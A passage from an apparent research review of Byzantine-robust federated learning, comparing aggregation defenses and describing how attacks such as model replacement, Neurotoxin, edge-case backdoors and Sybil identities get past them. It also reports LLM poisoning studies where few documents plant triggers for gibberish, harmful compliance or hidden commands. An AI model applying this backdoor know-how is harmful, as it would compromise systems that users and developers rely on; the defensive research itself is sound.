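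|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Krum | 11 | 10 | 75 | 77 |
| | Trimmed mean | 6 | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| | Median | 6 | 16 | 28 | 32 |
| Clothing | Krum | 16 | 16 | 90 | 91 |
| | Trimmed mean | 10 | 12 | 26 | 28 |
| | Median | 9 | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| Tissue samples | Krum | 29 | 43 | 73 | 81 |
| | Trimmed mean | 17 | 37 | 69 | 69 |
| | Median | 17 | 17 | 57 | 63 |

Training on deliberately wrong labels mostly did less harm than designed attacks, so a defense that passes this common test may still fail against them. Keeping honest updates secret usually helped little, because attackers with partial knowledge did almost as much damage as those who could see everything.

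Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr published two more attacks in 2021 that don't depend on a particular aggregation rule. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes both. The attackers add a multiple γ of a harmful direction to an ordinary-looking update. In Min-Max, they make γ as large as they can while keeping their update no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum instead limits the update's total distance from the honest ones, which is usually stricter. Under the independent noise assumed above, both limits allow a shift of about 1σ in every parameter. This is roughly three times the shift that controls the median with 12 attackers among 50, but it still doesn't make the update stand out to a distance filter.

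### Why small biases add up

A shift of 0.34σ is hard to notice in one round. The average of 38 honest updates has random noise of about 0.16σ, so the shift is only about twice the noise. Over 100 rounds, the noise adds up to only about 1.6σ because random errors partly cancel, while a shift in the same direction each round adds up to 34σ.

The lean moves the model away from the minimum until the honest gradients, which grow with distance, balance it and training stalls. If the loss near the minimum is a parabola, ax²/2, the gradient is ax, and the model stops where ax = −0.34σ. The remaining loss is about 0.06σ²/a, and further training doesn't remove it. If the loss is flat near the minimum, so that a is small, the model can end up far away.

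Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that this problem affects every rule without memory, because a rule that examines each round separately cannot distinguish a consistent bias from random noise. Their proof covers any method whose result would stay the same if participants swapped names between rounds, including the median, trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. For each such method, there is a training problem on which attackers can keep the loss above its minimum by an amount of order (f/n)σ²/a, however long training lasts.

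Karimireddy and colleagues also showed that medians can be biased even without attackers. If the noise is skewed, the median differs from the mean, and adding participants doesn't close the gap. In one of their examples, the mean is 1.5 and the median is 1.26. In an experiment where half of the images showed one digit and a quarter showed another, models trained with the coordinate-wise or geometric median never exceeded 75% accuracy because they learned only those two digits. They warn that skewed and heavy-tailed noise is typical of language tasks, so these rules may work poorly for language models even when every participant is honest.

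### Momentum and centered clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues' answer is to give the system a memory in the form of momentum, the running average that each participant sends in place of its latest gradient:

m_t = (1 − β)g_t + βm_{t−1},

where g_t is its gradient in round t and β is a number such as 0.9. Averaging over rounds cancels much of an honest participant's noise but none of a consistent lean. With β = 0.9, the standard deviation of honest updates falls to about 23% of its former value. Attackers who want to stay inside the spread must then reduce their lean from 0.34σ to about 0.08σ.

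The second part is centered clipping, a rule that limits how far each participant can pull the result away from a reference point v:

new v = v + (1/n) × (sum of (x_i − v) × min(1, τ/‖x_i − v‖)).

The reference point is normally the previous round's result, and τ is the largest difference from it that any one value can contribute to the average. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 16 honest participants send 1 and four Byzantine ones send −1. Ordinary clipping at the median length gave 0.6. If the previous result was 1 and τ is 0.1, the four attackers can lower the new result only to 0.98.

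Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, with momentum and a suitable aggregation rule, the gradient approaches zero as training continues, even under attack. The proof assumes that honest participants draw their data from the same source and that their noise has limited variance. The guarantee for centered clipping holds only up to about 10% Byzantine participants, and it is loose. At that share, it allows a squared error 400 times the typical squared distance between two honest updates, although Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to improve the constant. In CIFAR-10 experiments with 25 participants, five of them Byzantine in most tests, momentum generally helped every rule, and centered clipping almost always did best.

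The proof also requires the same identities to be Byzantine throughout. If attackers can switch identities every round, the impossibility result applies to methods with memory as well. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, which an open system may be unable or unwilling to do. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024), which studies attackers that switch, calls momentum the leading approach but notes that past misbehavior can keep affecting training after a participant turns honest, for as long as the memory lasts.

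### How the defenses have held up

Attackers can also target the reference point used in centered clipping. Any participant that knows the learning rate can compute this point from two successive versions of the model, and an update within the clipping radius τ of it passes unchanged, whichever direction it deviates in. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) presents an attack on centered clipping and other robust rules. In one set of CIFAR-10 results covering twelve configurations, the attack left accuracy between 18% and 58%.

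*PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) compares defenses on CIFAR-10 with ten participants, three of them Byzantine. It tunes the strength of the attacks to each defense and strengthens the older rules with nearest-neighbor mixing. The table shows final accuracy, in percent, under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. The "no attack" column is for the trimmed mean.

| Training setup | No attack | Trimmed mean | Krum | Centered clipping | PRODIGY |
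|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar data, 1 local step | 78 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 77 |
| The same, with momentum | 78 | 51 | 48 | 55 | 77 |
| Similar data, 10 local steps | 86 | 58 | 54 | 58 | 85 |
| The same, with momentum | 85 | 81 | 80 | 80 | 84 |
| Very different data, 10 local steps, momentum | 77 | 11 | 19 | 25 | 57 |

An accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing. When participants have similar data, combining momentum with several local steps recovers most of the accuracy lost to the attack, because both average out the noise in honest participants' updates. When their data differ greatly, accuracy under the older rules collapses again. In a test with similar data, momentum and one local step, centered clipping also fell to 10% accuracy when the attackers sent a strongly scaled reverse gradient. Attackers made up 30% of the participants in that test, three times the share that the proof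 covers.

PRODIGY, the new rule, lowers the weight of updates that are suspiciously alike, since colluders often send identical copies. Its good results are tentative because Ergisi and colleagues did not test an attack designed against it, and they leave the best strategy for colluders to future work. One obvious strategy is to add different noise to each copy. PRODIGY also needs a good estimate of f, and when participants' data differed widely, it did worse than plain averaging against attackers who simply reversed their own updates (47% versus 64%). *XFED* (2026) presents an attack that needs no collusion, so attackers may not always show signs of coordination.

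Some recent defenses use trusted data as well as the updates. Xiao and colleagues have the server compute a trusted direction from a small, vetted dataset and pull participants' updates toward it. This defense can tolerate a larger share of attackers than the usual limit allows, but only if someone trustworthy holds representative data.

Attackers who know the defense therefore still have the advantage over rules that only compare updates, except when honest participants' updates have little noise and their data are similar. How much of this carries over to large language models is uncertain, because the networks in these experiments have at most a few million parameters. Language-model runs also use large batches and many local steps, which should leave attackers less noise to hide in.

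### How many attackers are realistic?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that most of this research assumes far too many attackers. They think an attacker could control only a tiny share of a large deployed system, and that simple defenses that use few resources are then enough.

The formula from *A Little Is Enough* limits ten attackers among 1,000 participants to a shift of only 0.01σ, compared with 0.34σ for 12 attackers among 50. Even ordinary norm clipping works well here, because ten attackers can move the average by no more than about 2% of the maximum update length.

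However, this objection, like the estimate of 200,000 devices in *XFED*, holds only where each participant is a separate, real device. An attacker needs 316 extra identities to make up 24% of a system with 1,000 honest participants, and creating 316 accounts is much easier than breaking into 316 phones. In a run the size of Covenant-72B, four of the 17 or so updates in each round would be enough.

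The fake participants may not need to do any training. If the run lets participants download each other's updates, an attacker can estimate μ and σ from them and send the same shifted update under every name.

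## What happens when honest participants hold different data?

Suppose nine honest participants train a model. For one parameter, five send an update of 0 and four send an update of 1, because only those four have data that support changing it. Averaging the updates gives 4/9, or about 0.44, but the median is 0, so using the median leaves the parameter unchanged and the model learns nothing from those four participants' data.

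Medians can also ignore rare examples when everyone draws from the same data, but larger batches solve that problem. Larger batches do not help when participants hold different data, because they bring each participant's update closer to the average for its own data, and those averages differ.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured the effect using images of handwritten digits. They made each digit about half as common as the one before it, sorted the images by digit and divided them among the participants, so about half of the participants had only the most common digit. With no attackers, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. Even the lower scores overstate how well the models recognized the digits, because the test images had the same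 imbalance, and a model could score 87.5% by recognizing only the three most common digits.

### Dissent that looks like an attack

Now suppose the four participants who send 1 may be attackers. As in the proof of the lower bound on κ, a rule that guards against four attackers must return 0, because the five zeros may be the only honest updates. It therefore returns 0 even when all four who send 1 are honest and the right answer is 0.44. Only outside information, such as what data each participant holds, could distinguish the two cases.

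Attackers can exploit this without sending anything unusual. In the mimic attack, introduced by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, every attacker copies the updates of one honest participant. The attackers first watch the honest updates for about one pass through the data, find the direction in which those updates vary most, and pick a participant whose updates lie far along it. No filter can remove the copies without also removing the original. But the copies make that participant's data count several times, and a median or Krum may select its updates and ignore everyone else's.

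When five of 25 participants copied the same participant, the attack had little effect if everyone had similar data. When the participants held different digits, accuracy fell to 37% with Krum and 64% with the coordinate-wise median. Plain averaging still reached 93%, because the copies only shifted some weight toward the copied participant.

### How much disagreement is too much?

The training guarantee for robust rules assumed that the spread of the honest gradients never exceeds some fixed G². Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that this assumption fails even for very simple models. In their example, two honest participants train a model with one parameter, w, and their gradients are w and 0. The spread is w²/4, which grows without limit as w grows.

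They use a more flexible condition called (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity:

average of ‖g_i − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B²‖ḡ‖²,

where g_i is honest participant i's gradient on all of its data and ḡ is the honest average. G measures the disagreement that remains at the end of training, where the average gradient is zero. B lets participants disagree more while the average gradient is still large. In the example, ḡ is w/2, so the spread equals ‖ḡ‖² exactly, which gives G = 0 and B = 1.

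Allouah and colleagues proved that under this condition no training algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

The familiar limit of one half is the special case B = 0. Below the limit, there are still training problems on which every algorithm ends with

(slope of the honest participants' average loss)² ≥ (G²/4) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f).

The table applies both formulas to 20 participants. Its last column shows how many attackers the clipping rule from *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* can provably handle. Allouah and colleagues' convergence proof requires κB² < 1, and for this rule κ = 2f/(n − 3f).

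| B | Breakdown point | Most attackers any algorithm can tolerate | Smallest guaranteed squared slope, f = 3 | Most attackers the clipping rule provably tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 9 | 0.05 G² | 6 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 6 | 0.07 G² | 3 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 3 | 0.38 G² | 1 |

The proof again relies on two situations that look identical. Each participant's loss is a bowl-shaped curve whose lowest point is the parameter value that best fits its data. Among 20 participants, four have steep curves with their lowest point at 10, four have steep curves with their lowest point at 0, and twelve have nearly flat curves with their lowest point at 0. The steep curves bend 100 times as sharply as the flat ones. Either steep group could be Byzantine. If the steep group at 0 is Byzantine, the best value for the honest participants is about 9.7, because their four steep curves outweigh the twelve flat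 ones. If the steep group at 10 is Byzantine, the best value is 0.

As the twelve bowls get flatter, the honest gradients differ more, and far from the lowest points the ratio of their spread to the squared average gradient approaches 12/4 = 3. If B² can be 3, the twelve bowls can be arbitrarily flat and the two possible answers arbitrarily far apart. For n participants, the limiting ratio is (n − 2f)/f, and setting it equal to B² gives f/n = 1/(2 + B²).

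B is hard to know in advance. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues give an upper bound that depends on how much the loss's curvature varies. If the sharpest curvature is ten times the gentlest, B² is at most 19, and the breakdown point could be as low as 4.8%. Real problems may be much milder. When the group trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest participants who each held a single digit, four robust rules all failed once attackers exceeded a quarter of the total. A better rule might have tolerated more attackers, but these attackers only reversed their gradients, and a subtler attack might have needed fewer of them.

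Attackers can slow training as well as spoil its result. In the convergence proof, progress per step shrinks by a factor of 1 − κB², so a run with κB² = 0.5 may need twice as many steps. Faster optimization methods seem to make matters worse. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* shows that its accelerated method tolerates a smaller share of attackers than ordinary gradient descent does. For a loss whose curvature varies by a factor of 100, the worst-case shares are on the order of 0.1% and 1%. (All these limits assume a server that sees every update. Without one, they also depend on who is connected to whom.)

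### Mixing updates before combining them

One way to protect unusual honest updates is to blend them with others before a robust rule sees them. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi call their version bucketing:

1. The server shuffles the n updates randomly.
2. It divides them into groups, or buckets, of s updates each.
3. It averages each bucket.
4. It applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the averages.

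With the same nine honest participants in buckets of three, each bucket's average usually combines zeros and ones. The median of the three averages is 1/3 in 79% of shuffles and 2/3 in the other 21%, so over many rounds it averages 0.40. That is close to the true mean of 0.44, whereas the median without bucketing was always 0.

However, one attacker can spoil a whole bucket. Using buckets of size s divides the variance of the honest inputs by s, but it can also multiply the share of bad inputs by s. Grouping 25 participants in pairs, with one left over, gives 13 buckets, and seven attackers could spoil a majority of them.

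Karimireddy, He and Jaggi found that pairs worked well. The table shows accuracy, in percent, for digits split unevenly among participants. The two experiments used different datasets and training lengths, so only the effect of bucketing within each experiment is comparable.

| Rule | No attackers, rare digits | With bucketing | Mimic attack | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
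| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centered clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Centered clipping worked almost as well without bucketing. It shortens unusual updates but keeps them in the average, so it does not have to find one typical participant when there is none. Krum does have to find one, and in another test, with two attackers among 20 participants, it selected the attackers' updates almost every time until bucketing made its selections more even.

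Nearest-neighbor mixing groups updates by similarity instead of at random. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. The server has to compare every pair of updates, so the method needs about as much computation as Krum.

The dissenters benefit less as the server prepares for more attackers (f). If f = 1 in the nine-participant example, each update is replaced by an average of eight updates. The zeros become 3/8 and the ones become 1/2, so the median is 0.375. The median falls to 0.29 with f = 2 and 0.17 with f = 3. With f = 4 it is 0 again, so the four dissenters affect the median only if the server assumes that at least one of them is honest.

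In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing changes a rule's robustness coefficient from κ to at most

8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1).

This is a large improvement when attackers are rare. With one attacker among 100 participants, the geometric median's bound falls from about 4.1 to 0.41. But with four attackers among 20, the new bound is 16, while the geometric median alone guarantees 7.1. The proof therefore doesn't explain why mixing should help in small groups with many attackers.

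In experiments, it often does help. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 17 participants, four of them Byzantine, and very uneven data. They tested each defense against five attacks, and the table shows its accuracy, in percent, under the most damaging one. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbor mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
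| Krum | 10 | 36 | 70 |
| Geometric median | 58 | 40 | 75 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19 | 43 | 75 |
| Trimmed mean | 27 | 43 | 79 |

These are the best accuracies at any point during training, so the final models may have been worse. Mixing also didn't always help. Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, the geometric median reached 92% alone and 81% with mixing. Bucketing did poorly partly because 17 participants form only nine buckets, and four attackers can spoil four of them.

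Nearest-neighbor mixing has done worse in harder tests. Ergisi and colleagues combined it with a trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, with 20 participants and very uneven data. Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, accuracy was 53% with two attackers, 32% with four and 16% with six. They also tested it on handwriting from different people, where the classes are similar but the style varies. With six attackers among 20 participants and no momentum, accuracy fell from 88% to between 5% and 6% when mixing was combined with either of the two medians, the trimmed mean or Krum. Mixing with centered clipping kept accuracy at 80% against this attack, but accuracy fell to 6% when the attackers sent a strongly scaled reverse gradient.

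No amount of mixing can remove the error that comes from G, because the lower bound applies to every algorithm. That error is absent only when G is zero, meaning that one model suits every honest participant's data perfectly. Honest gradients then all vanish at the same point, so an attacker's update stands out late in training. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi suggest that very large networks come close to this, and they found that B² also fell as they widened a small network. Their proof holds only if B² is below 1/(60cδ), where δ is the Byzantine share and c is a constant that depends on the rule. Even if c were 1, a Byzantine share of 10% would require B² below 0.17.

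### Does filtering defeat the purpose of collaboration?

People usually pool their data because others have something they lack. An update may look unusual because it carries new information. *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Raynal and Troncoso, 2024) argues that this creates a conflict no choice of filter can resolve.

Some filters accept an update if it lies within a distance δ of a reference point, such as the judge's own update. An attacker can then move the model by up to δ per round, so a small δ slows the attack without stopping it, and it also slows honest learning. Raynal and Troncoso demonstrated this on handwritten digits with 20 participants, two of whom tried to set every parameter to zero. Each honest participant clipped incoming updates to within δ of its own. With δ = 0.5, the attackers made little progress in 50 passes through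 the data, but honest participants learned nothing even when nobody attacked. With δ = 5, honest participants learned quickly when there was no attack, but the attackers gained almost complete control when there was one.

The damage can be hard to see in an overall error rate. In a test on diabetes records with two attackers among ten participants, the error rate settled at 32%, matching the best result in the study that Raynal and Troncoso were reproducing. But the models predicted "no diabetes" for every patient, and they scored well only because most patients in the test set did not have the disease.

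Other filters check whether an update improves the model on the judge's own data. Raynal and Troncoso define a participant's learning potential as the difference between the accuracy it could reach using everyone's data and the accuracy it could reach alone. Participants with few or unrepresentative examples have a lot to learn but judge updates poorly, while those with enough representative data to judge well have little reason to collaborate. In one experiment, a participant with a tenth of the digit images accepted about a third of the updates that made the model worse on the full data.

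The argument is strongest for data that only a few participants hold. If a rare disease is missing from the judge's records, an update that teaches the model to recognize it looks useless, and one that destroys this ability looks harmless.

But it goes too far as a general verdict on robust aggregation. Its theorem about distance filters concerns perfect detection, while rules such as the trimmed mean are only meant to limit the damage. The proof also has a participant find a good model by searching through all the updates near the reference point. Raynal and Troncoso concede that this is inefficient, and it would be infeasible for a large network. Judging a model can also take far less data than training one. A random sample of 2,500 test images measures accuracy with a standard error of at most one percentage point, however many parameters the model has. Someone with 2,500 images can therefore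 detect a general loss of accuracy and still have much to gain from other people's data. The experiment with a tenth of the images is weak evidence against this, since it included no attackers and many of the honest participants' updates may have been only slightly harmful.

Recent rules try to keep more of the unusual updates. The rule from Xiao and colleagues, which pulls updates toward a direction r based on the server's trusted data, turns an update g into

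(1 − λ)(‖r‖/‖g‖)g + λr, with λ = c(1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between g and r, and c is 0.5 in the experiments. The rule first gives every update the length of r. An update that agrees with r keeps its direction. One at a right angle to r keeps half of its own content, whereas an older method called FLTrust would ignore it completely. One that points the opposite way has λ = 1, so r replaces it entirely.

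This helps participants whose data differ moderately from the server's, but it doesn't solve the minority-data problem. When Xiao and colleagues removed three classes of images from the trusted data, accuracy fell because r no longer pointed toward learning those classes. The model still did better than FLTrust did with complete trusted data. The paper's convergence proof also assumes that honest updates agree with r on average.

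PRODIGY, the rule that penalizes suspiciously similar updates, needs no trusted data. It combines that penalty with a score for closeness to other updates, drops the f updates with the lowest combined scores and takes a weighted average of the rest. It can still drop honest updates that differ from the others, which may reduce accuracy. On very uneven CIFAR-10 data with ten local steps, momentum and no attackers, PRODIGY reached 66% accuracy, compared with 77% for a trimmed mean with nearest-neighbor mixing.

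### Drawing everyone's data from one pool

Hospitals and phone owners cannot avoid the problem by sharing their records, because they use federated learning to keep those records private. Much of the text used to pretrain language models is public, however, so an organizer can pool it and assign each participant a random sample.

When honest participants sample from the same data, their updates differ only by chance. With large enough samples, G and B are close to zero, and the breakdown point returns to one half. Larger batches also help again, since quadrupling the batch size halves the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi note that earlier researchers had overcome differences in data when the server has the whole training set, as in volunteer computing. Some of those methods have several participants compute the same gradients so that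 the server can compare the answers.

A common pool of data also removes most of the conflict that Raynal and Troncoso describe. The main benefit of collaboration in an open pretraining run is more efficient training, which they treat as a minor, hypothetical benefit. Participants contribute computing power, and the organizer already has the data, so the organizer can keep a representative test set and judge updates well. It still needs the participants because it could not afford to train the model alone.

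The arrangement works only if participants train on their assigned text, so open runs have to check that they do. Rare material can still get lost if batches are small. Suppose one document in 1,000 is in a particular language, and certain parameters matter only for that language. With 100 documents per participant, about 90% of participants see no documents in that language and send 0 for those parameters, so the median is 0. With 5,000 documents each, more than 99% see at least one.

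## Do robust rules stop backdoors?

A rule that ignores rare data sometimes stops a backdoor, because only the attacker's data contain it, but attackers who plan for the rule can usually get one past it. To do general damage, attackers have to outweigh the honest participants on the main task, but a backdoor adds a behavior that honest participants are training neither for nor against. A backdoor also leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so a system that scores updates by their effect on the loss can miss it.

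The guarantees for robust rules do not exclude backdoors because they limit only the distance between the result and the honest average. In the earlier example of a model with a million parameters, even the best possible rule may miss that average by 5.8 when four of 20 participants are attackers. Changing 1,000 parameters by 0.1 each, ten times the usual difference, moves the result by only 3.2, which is within that margin.

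Honest training also resists backdoors less than it resists attacks that push a model away from its minimum, which eventually stall. If the honest data include nothing like the backdoor's inputs, the honest loss barely changes as the backdoor forms, and small pushes can add up over many rounds. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that any rule that lets a model learn must accept updates that differ slightly from the rest. Such a rule will also accept a subtle enough backdoor.

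### Replacing the whole model

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, introduced an attack called model replacement. The attacker trains a private model X that does the ordinary task well and also contains the backdoor, then sends an update large enough to turn the server's average into X. The server computes

new G = G + (η/n) × (sum of L_i − G over the round's participants),

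where G is the shared model, L_i is participant i's model after local training, n is the total number of participants, and η sets how far the server moves. Late in training, the honest differences are small and largely cancel, so the attacker can treat their sum as zero. It sends

G + (n/η)(X − G),

and the server's factor η/n cancels the attacker's n/η, leaving X. This is the earlier trick of sending nT − S to move an average to T, except that S is now close to zero and the attacker doesn't need to know it.

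The attacker multiplied its difference by 100 in both an image experiment, where n was 100 and η was 1, and a word-prediction experiment with about 80,000 participants, where η was 800. In both, a single malicious update raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without affecting ordinary accuracy. The rate then fell as honest training continued, although even a weak backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds.

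Poisoning only the training data failed in a single round. Over repeated rounds of word prediction, eight attackers using model replacement reached an average success rate of 50%. With poisoned data alone, the same result took 400 attackers according to the paper's introduction, but about 2,000 according to the percentage in its results. Krum made model replacement more effective, because when it selects the attacker's update, it discards all the others.

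### The case for clipping and noise

A server can easily limit an update that is 100 times its normal length by clipping its norm. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested this defense on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 participants in each round. The attacker wanted the model to misread one digit in certain people's handwriting. It took part in every round and knew the clipping threshold.

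In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2, so clipping at 3 barely affected them. It limited the attacker's effect on the average to about 3/30 = 0.1, too little to establish the backdoor. Clipping at 5 did not stop the backdoor by itself, but adding a little random noise to each parameter weakened it further without much loss of ordinary accuracy. Attacks were also less successful when attackers made up less than 1% of all participants.

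In Sun and colleagues' experiments, unlike in earlier studies, honest participants had correctly labeled examples of the targeted digits, so their training could undo some of the damage. This setup is realistic for common inputs, but it makes the defense look stronger than it would be for inputs that only the attacker has.

Clipping has also done worse on text than on images. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), clipping cut a backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 images from 90% to 26%, and a tighter threshold with added noise cut it to 16%. On next-word prediction, clipping left success rates of 60% to 70%.

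One likely reason is that language models have separate parameters for each word in their vocabulary, and participants mostly change only those for words in their own data. These parameters made up 94% of the total in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes an attack that changes only the parameters of rare words, which honest participants seldom change. Clipping slowed this attack but hardly reduced its final success rate. Even noise strong enough to harm the main task left that rate at about 75%.

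### Backdoors on rare inputs

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) introduced edge-case backdoors, which target inputs that a model would normally handle correctly but that almost never occur in training or test data, such as an old style of handwriting. The backdoors worked on five image and text tasks with 200 to 80,000 participants, of whom 0.5% to 1% were attackers.

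Wang and colleagues then tested five defenses against one attacker that took part in every tenth round. On CIFAR-10, an attacker that only mislabeled its data got past norm clipping and the geometric median, but Krum and MultiKrum usually rejected its updates because they were too far from the others. An attacker that also kept its model within a chosen distance of the shared one could get past all five, including light noise. Heavier noise stopped the backdoor but reduced ordinary accuracy.

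These results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues because clipping works best when honest participants' data can correct the malicious changes that remain after clipping. When Wang and colleagues gave honest participants correctly labeled examples of the rare inputs, the attacks became less effective, although they remained fairly strong when honest participants held half of the examples.

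Defenses that reject edge-case backdoors can also reject honest participants with unusual data. In one test, ten honest participants held correctly labeled versions of the attacker's rare images. Krum never selected any of their updates, and MultiKrum did so only occasionally, when several of the ten took part in the same round.

Wang and colleagues also proved that a model that an attacker can fool by slightly altering its inputs is open to backdoors, under certain conditions. If input changes of size ε are enough to fool the model on k examples, an attacker can make it give the same wrong answers to the unaltered examples by changing one layer's parameters by at most

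ε√k/ρ,

where ρ measures how distinct that layer's responses to the examples are. The required change is therefore small if the model is easy to fool. However, the proof needs a layer with at least as many units as there are examples in total, ordinary ones included. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that would be a layer of more than 50,000 units.

### Making a backdoor last

A backdoor usually fades once the attacker leaves, because honest updates overwrite the parameters it depends on. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) made backdoors last longer by confining them to parameters that honest participants rarely change by much. This works because a small share of the entries in a typical honest update accounts for most of its length.

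Zhang and colleagues tested their Neurotoxin attack on a word predictor trained on Reddit comments with norm clipping in place. The attacker supplied 40 of up to 22,000 updates, or about 0.2%. After the attacker stopped, an ordinary backdoor stayed above 50% success for 11 rounds, and Neurotoxin's for 67. They report that, across ten language and image tasks, Neurotoxin can make backdoors last twice as long as the best earlier attacks did.

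A backdoor's durability matters most in models that keep training after release, such as those behind phone keyboards. Pretraining eventually stops, so a backdoor inserted near the end only has to survive whatever training follows.

### Attackers who know the defense

Fenaux and colleagues designed separate attacks against several defenses and assumed that the attackers see every honest update before sending their own. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 participants. The table shows the smallest number of attackers that broke each defense.

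| Defense | Attackers needed | Attack success (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 99.6 | 83.0 |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5 | 87.9 |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3 | 78.9 |
| Bucketing with median | 2 | 99.8 | 83.5 |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6 | 82.2 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9 | 76.2 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 1 | 87.5 | 79.0 |

FLAME groups updates by direction, then clips them and adds noise. Multi-Metrics compares updates using three similarity measures at once. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller dataset, in this case trusted images, and can overwrite a backdoor.

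Robust rules miss small deviations, while fine-tuning on clean data cannot undo large ones without damaging the model. Fenaux and colleagues therefore combined the two, so that any attack subtle enough to pass the rule would be weak enough for fine-tuning to remove. Their three best combinations, which used Krum, FLAME or Multi-Metrics, withstood every attack they tried with up to eight attackers among the 20 participants.

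This is the most promising result against informed attackers, but the evidence is experimental. It is still a conjecture that some combination leaves no gap. The server also needs representative trusted data. In the main experiments it had 2,000 images, slightly fewer than the average participant had.

### What a certificate promises

A certified defense gives a mathematical guarantee for individual predictions. *CRFL* (2021) presents the first certified defense against backdoors in federated learning. During training, the server clips the model's parameters and adds noise. At test time, it makes many copies of the model with different random noise and takes a majority vote of their predictions. As *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) explains, each test input gets a radius, and the prediction provably stays the same if the attacker's changes to the training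 data are smaller than that radius.

The certificate does not cover larger changes, and a participant in an open run can make changes of any size. The method would also be hard to use with a large language model, because many noisy copies of the model would have to answer every question, and a majority vote is difficult to define when no two answers are worded the same way.

### How many poisoned documents does a language model need?

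Attackers can also plant a backdoor by getting poisoned text into the training data instead of sending a manipulated update. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned text this takes in centralized pretraining. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each training set. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a particular phrase.

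The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model. That model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but backdooring it took no more poisoned documents. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned text.

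Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests only after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The number of poisoned examples needed does depend on the behavior. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50 for making fine-tuned models comply with harmful requests. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to take a hidden harmful action alongside its normal work. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, no matter how little clean data there was, and commonly took hold from about 1,000.

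Clean data can help the attacker. In Pallakonda and colleagues' tests, the hidden action tended to appear without the trigger when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, which would make the backdoor easier to notice. In another fine-tuning experiment, from *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a backdoor's success rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned and fell to zero when all of it was poisoned.

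Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that some backdoors can. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset so that a model trained on it would run a command the attacker chose, then post-trained the model on clean data. A 4-billion-parameter model still ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with one type of trigger, and on 10.5% with another.

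That dataset contained about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The attack sometimes worked with about 500,000 poisoned tokens, but a reliable backdoor of this kind seems to need far more poisoned data than one that makes a model produce gibberish. Larger models were again more vulnerable. With the more effective trigger, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model and 92.7% for the largest.

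### One participant among hundreds

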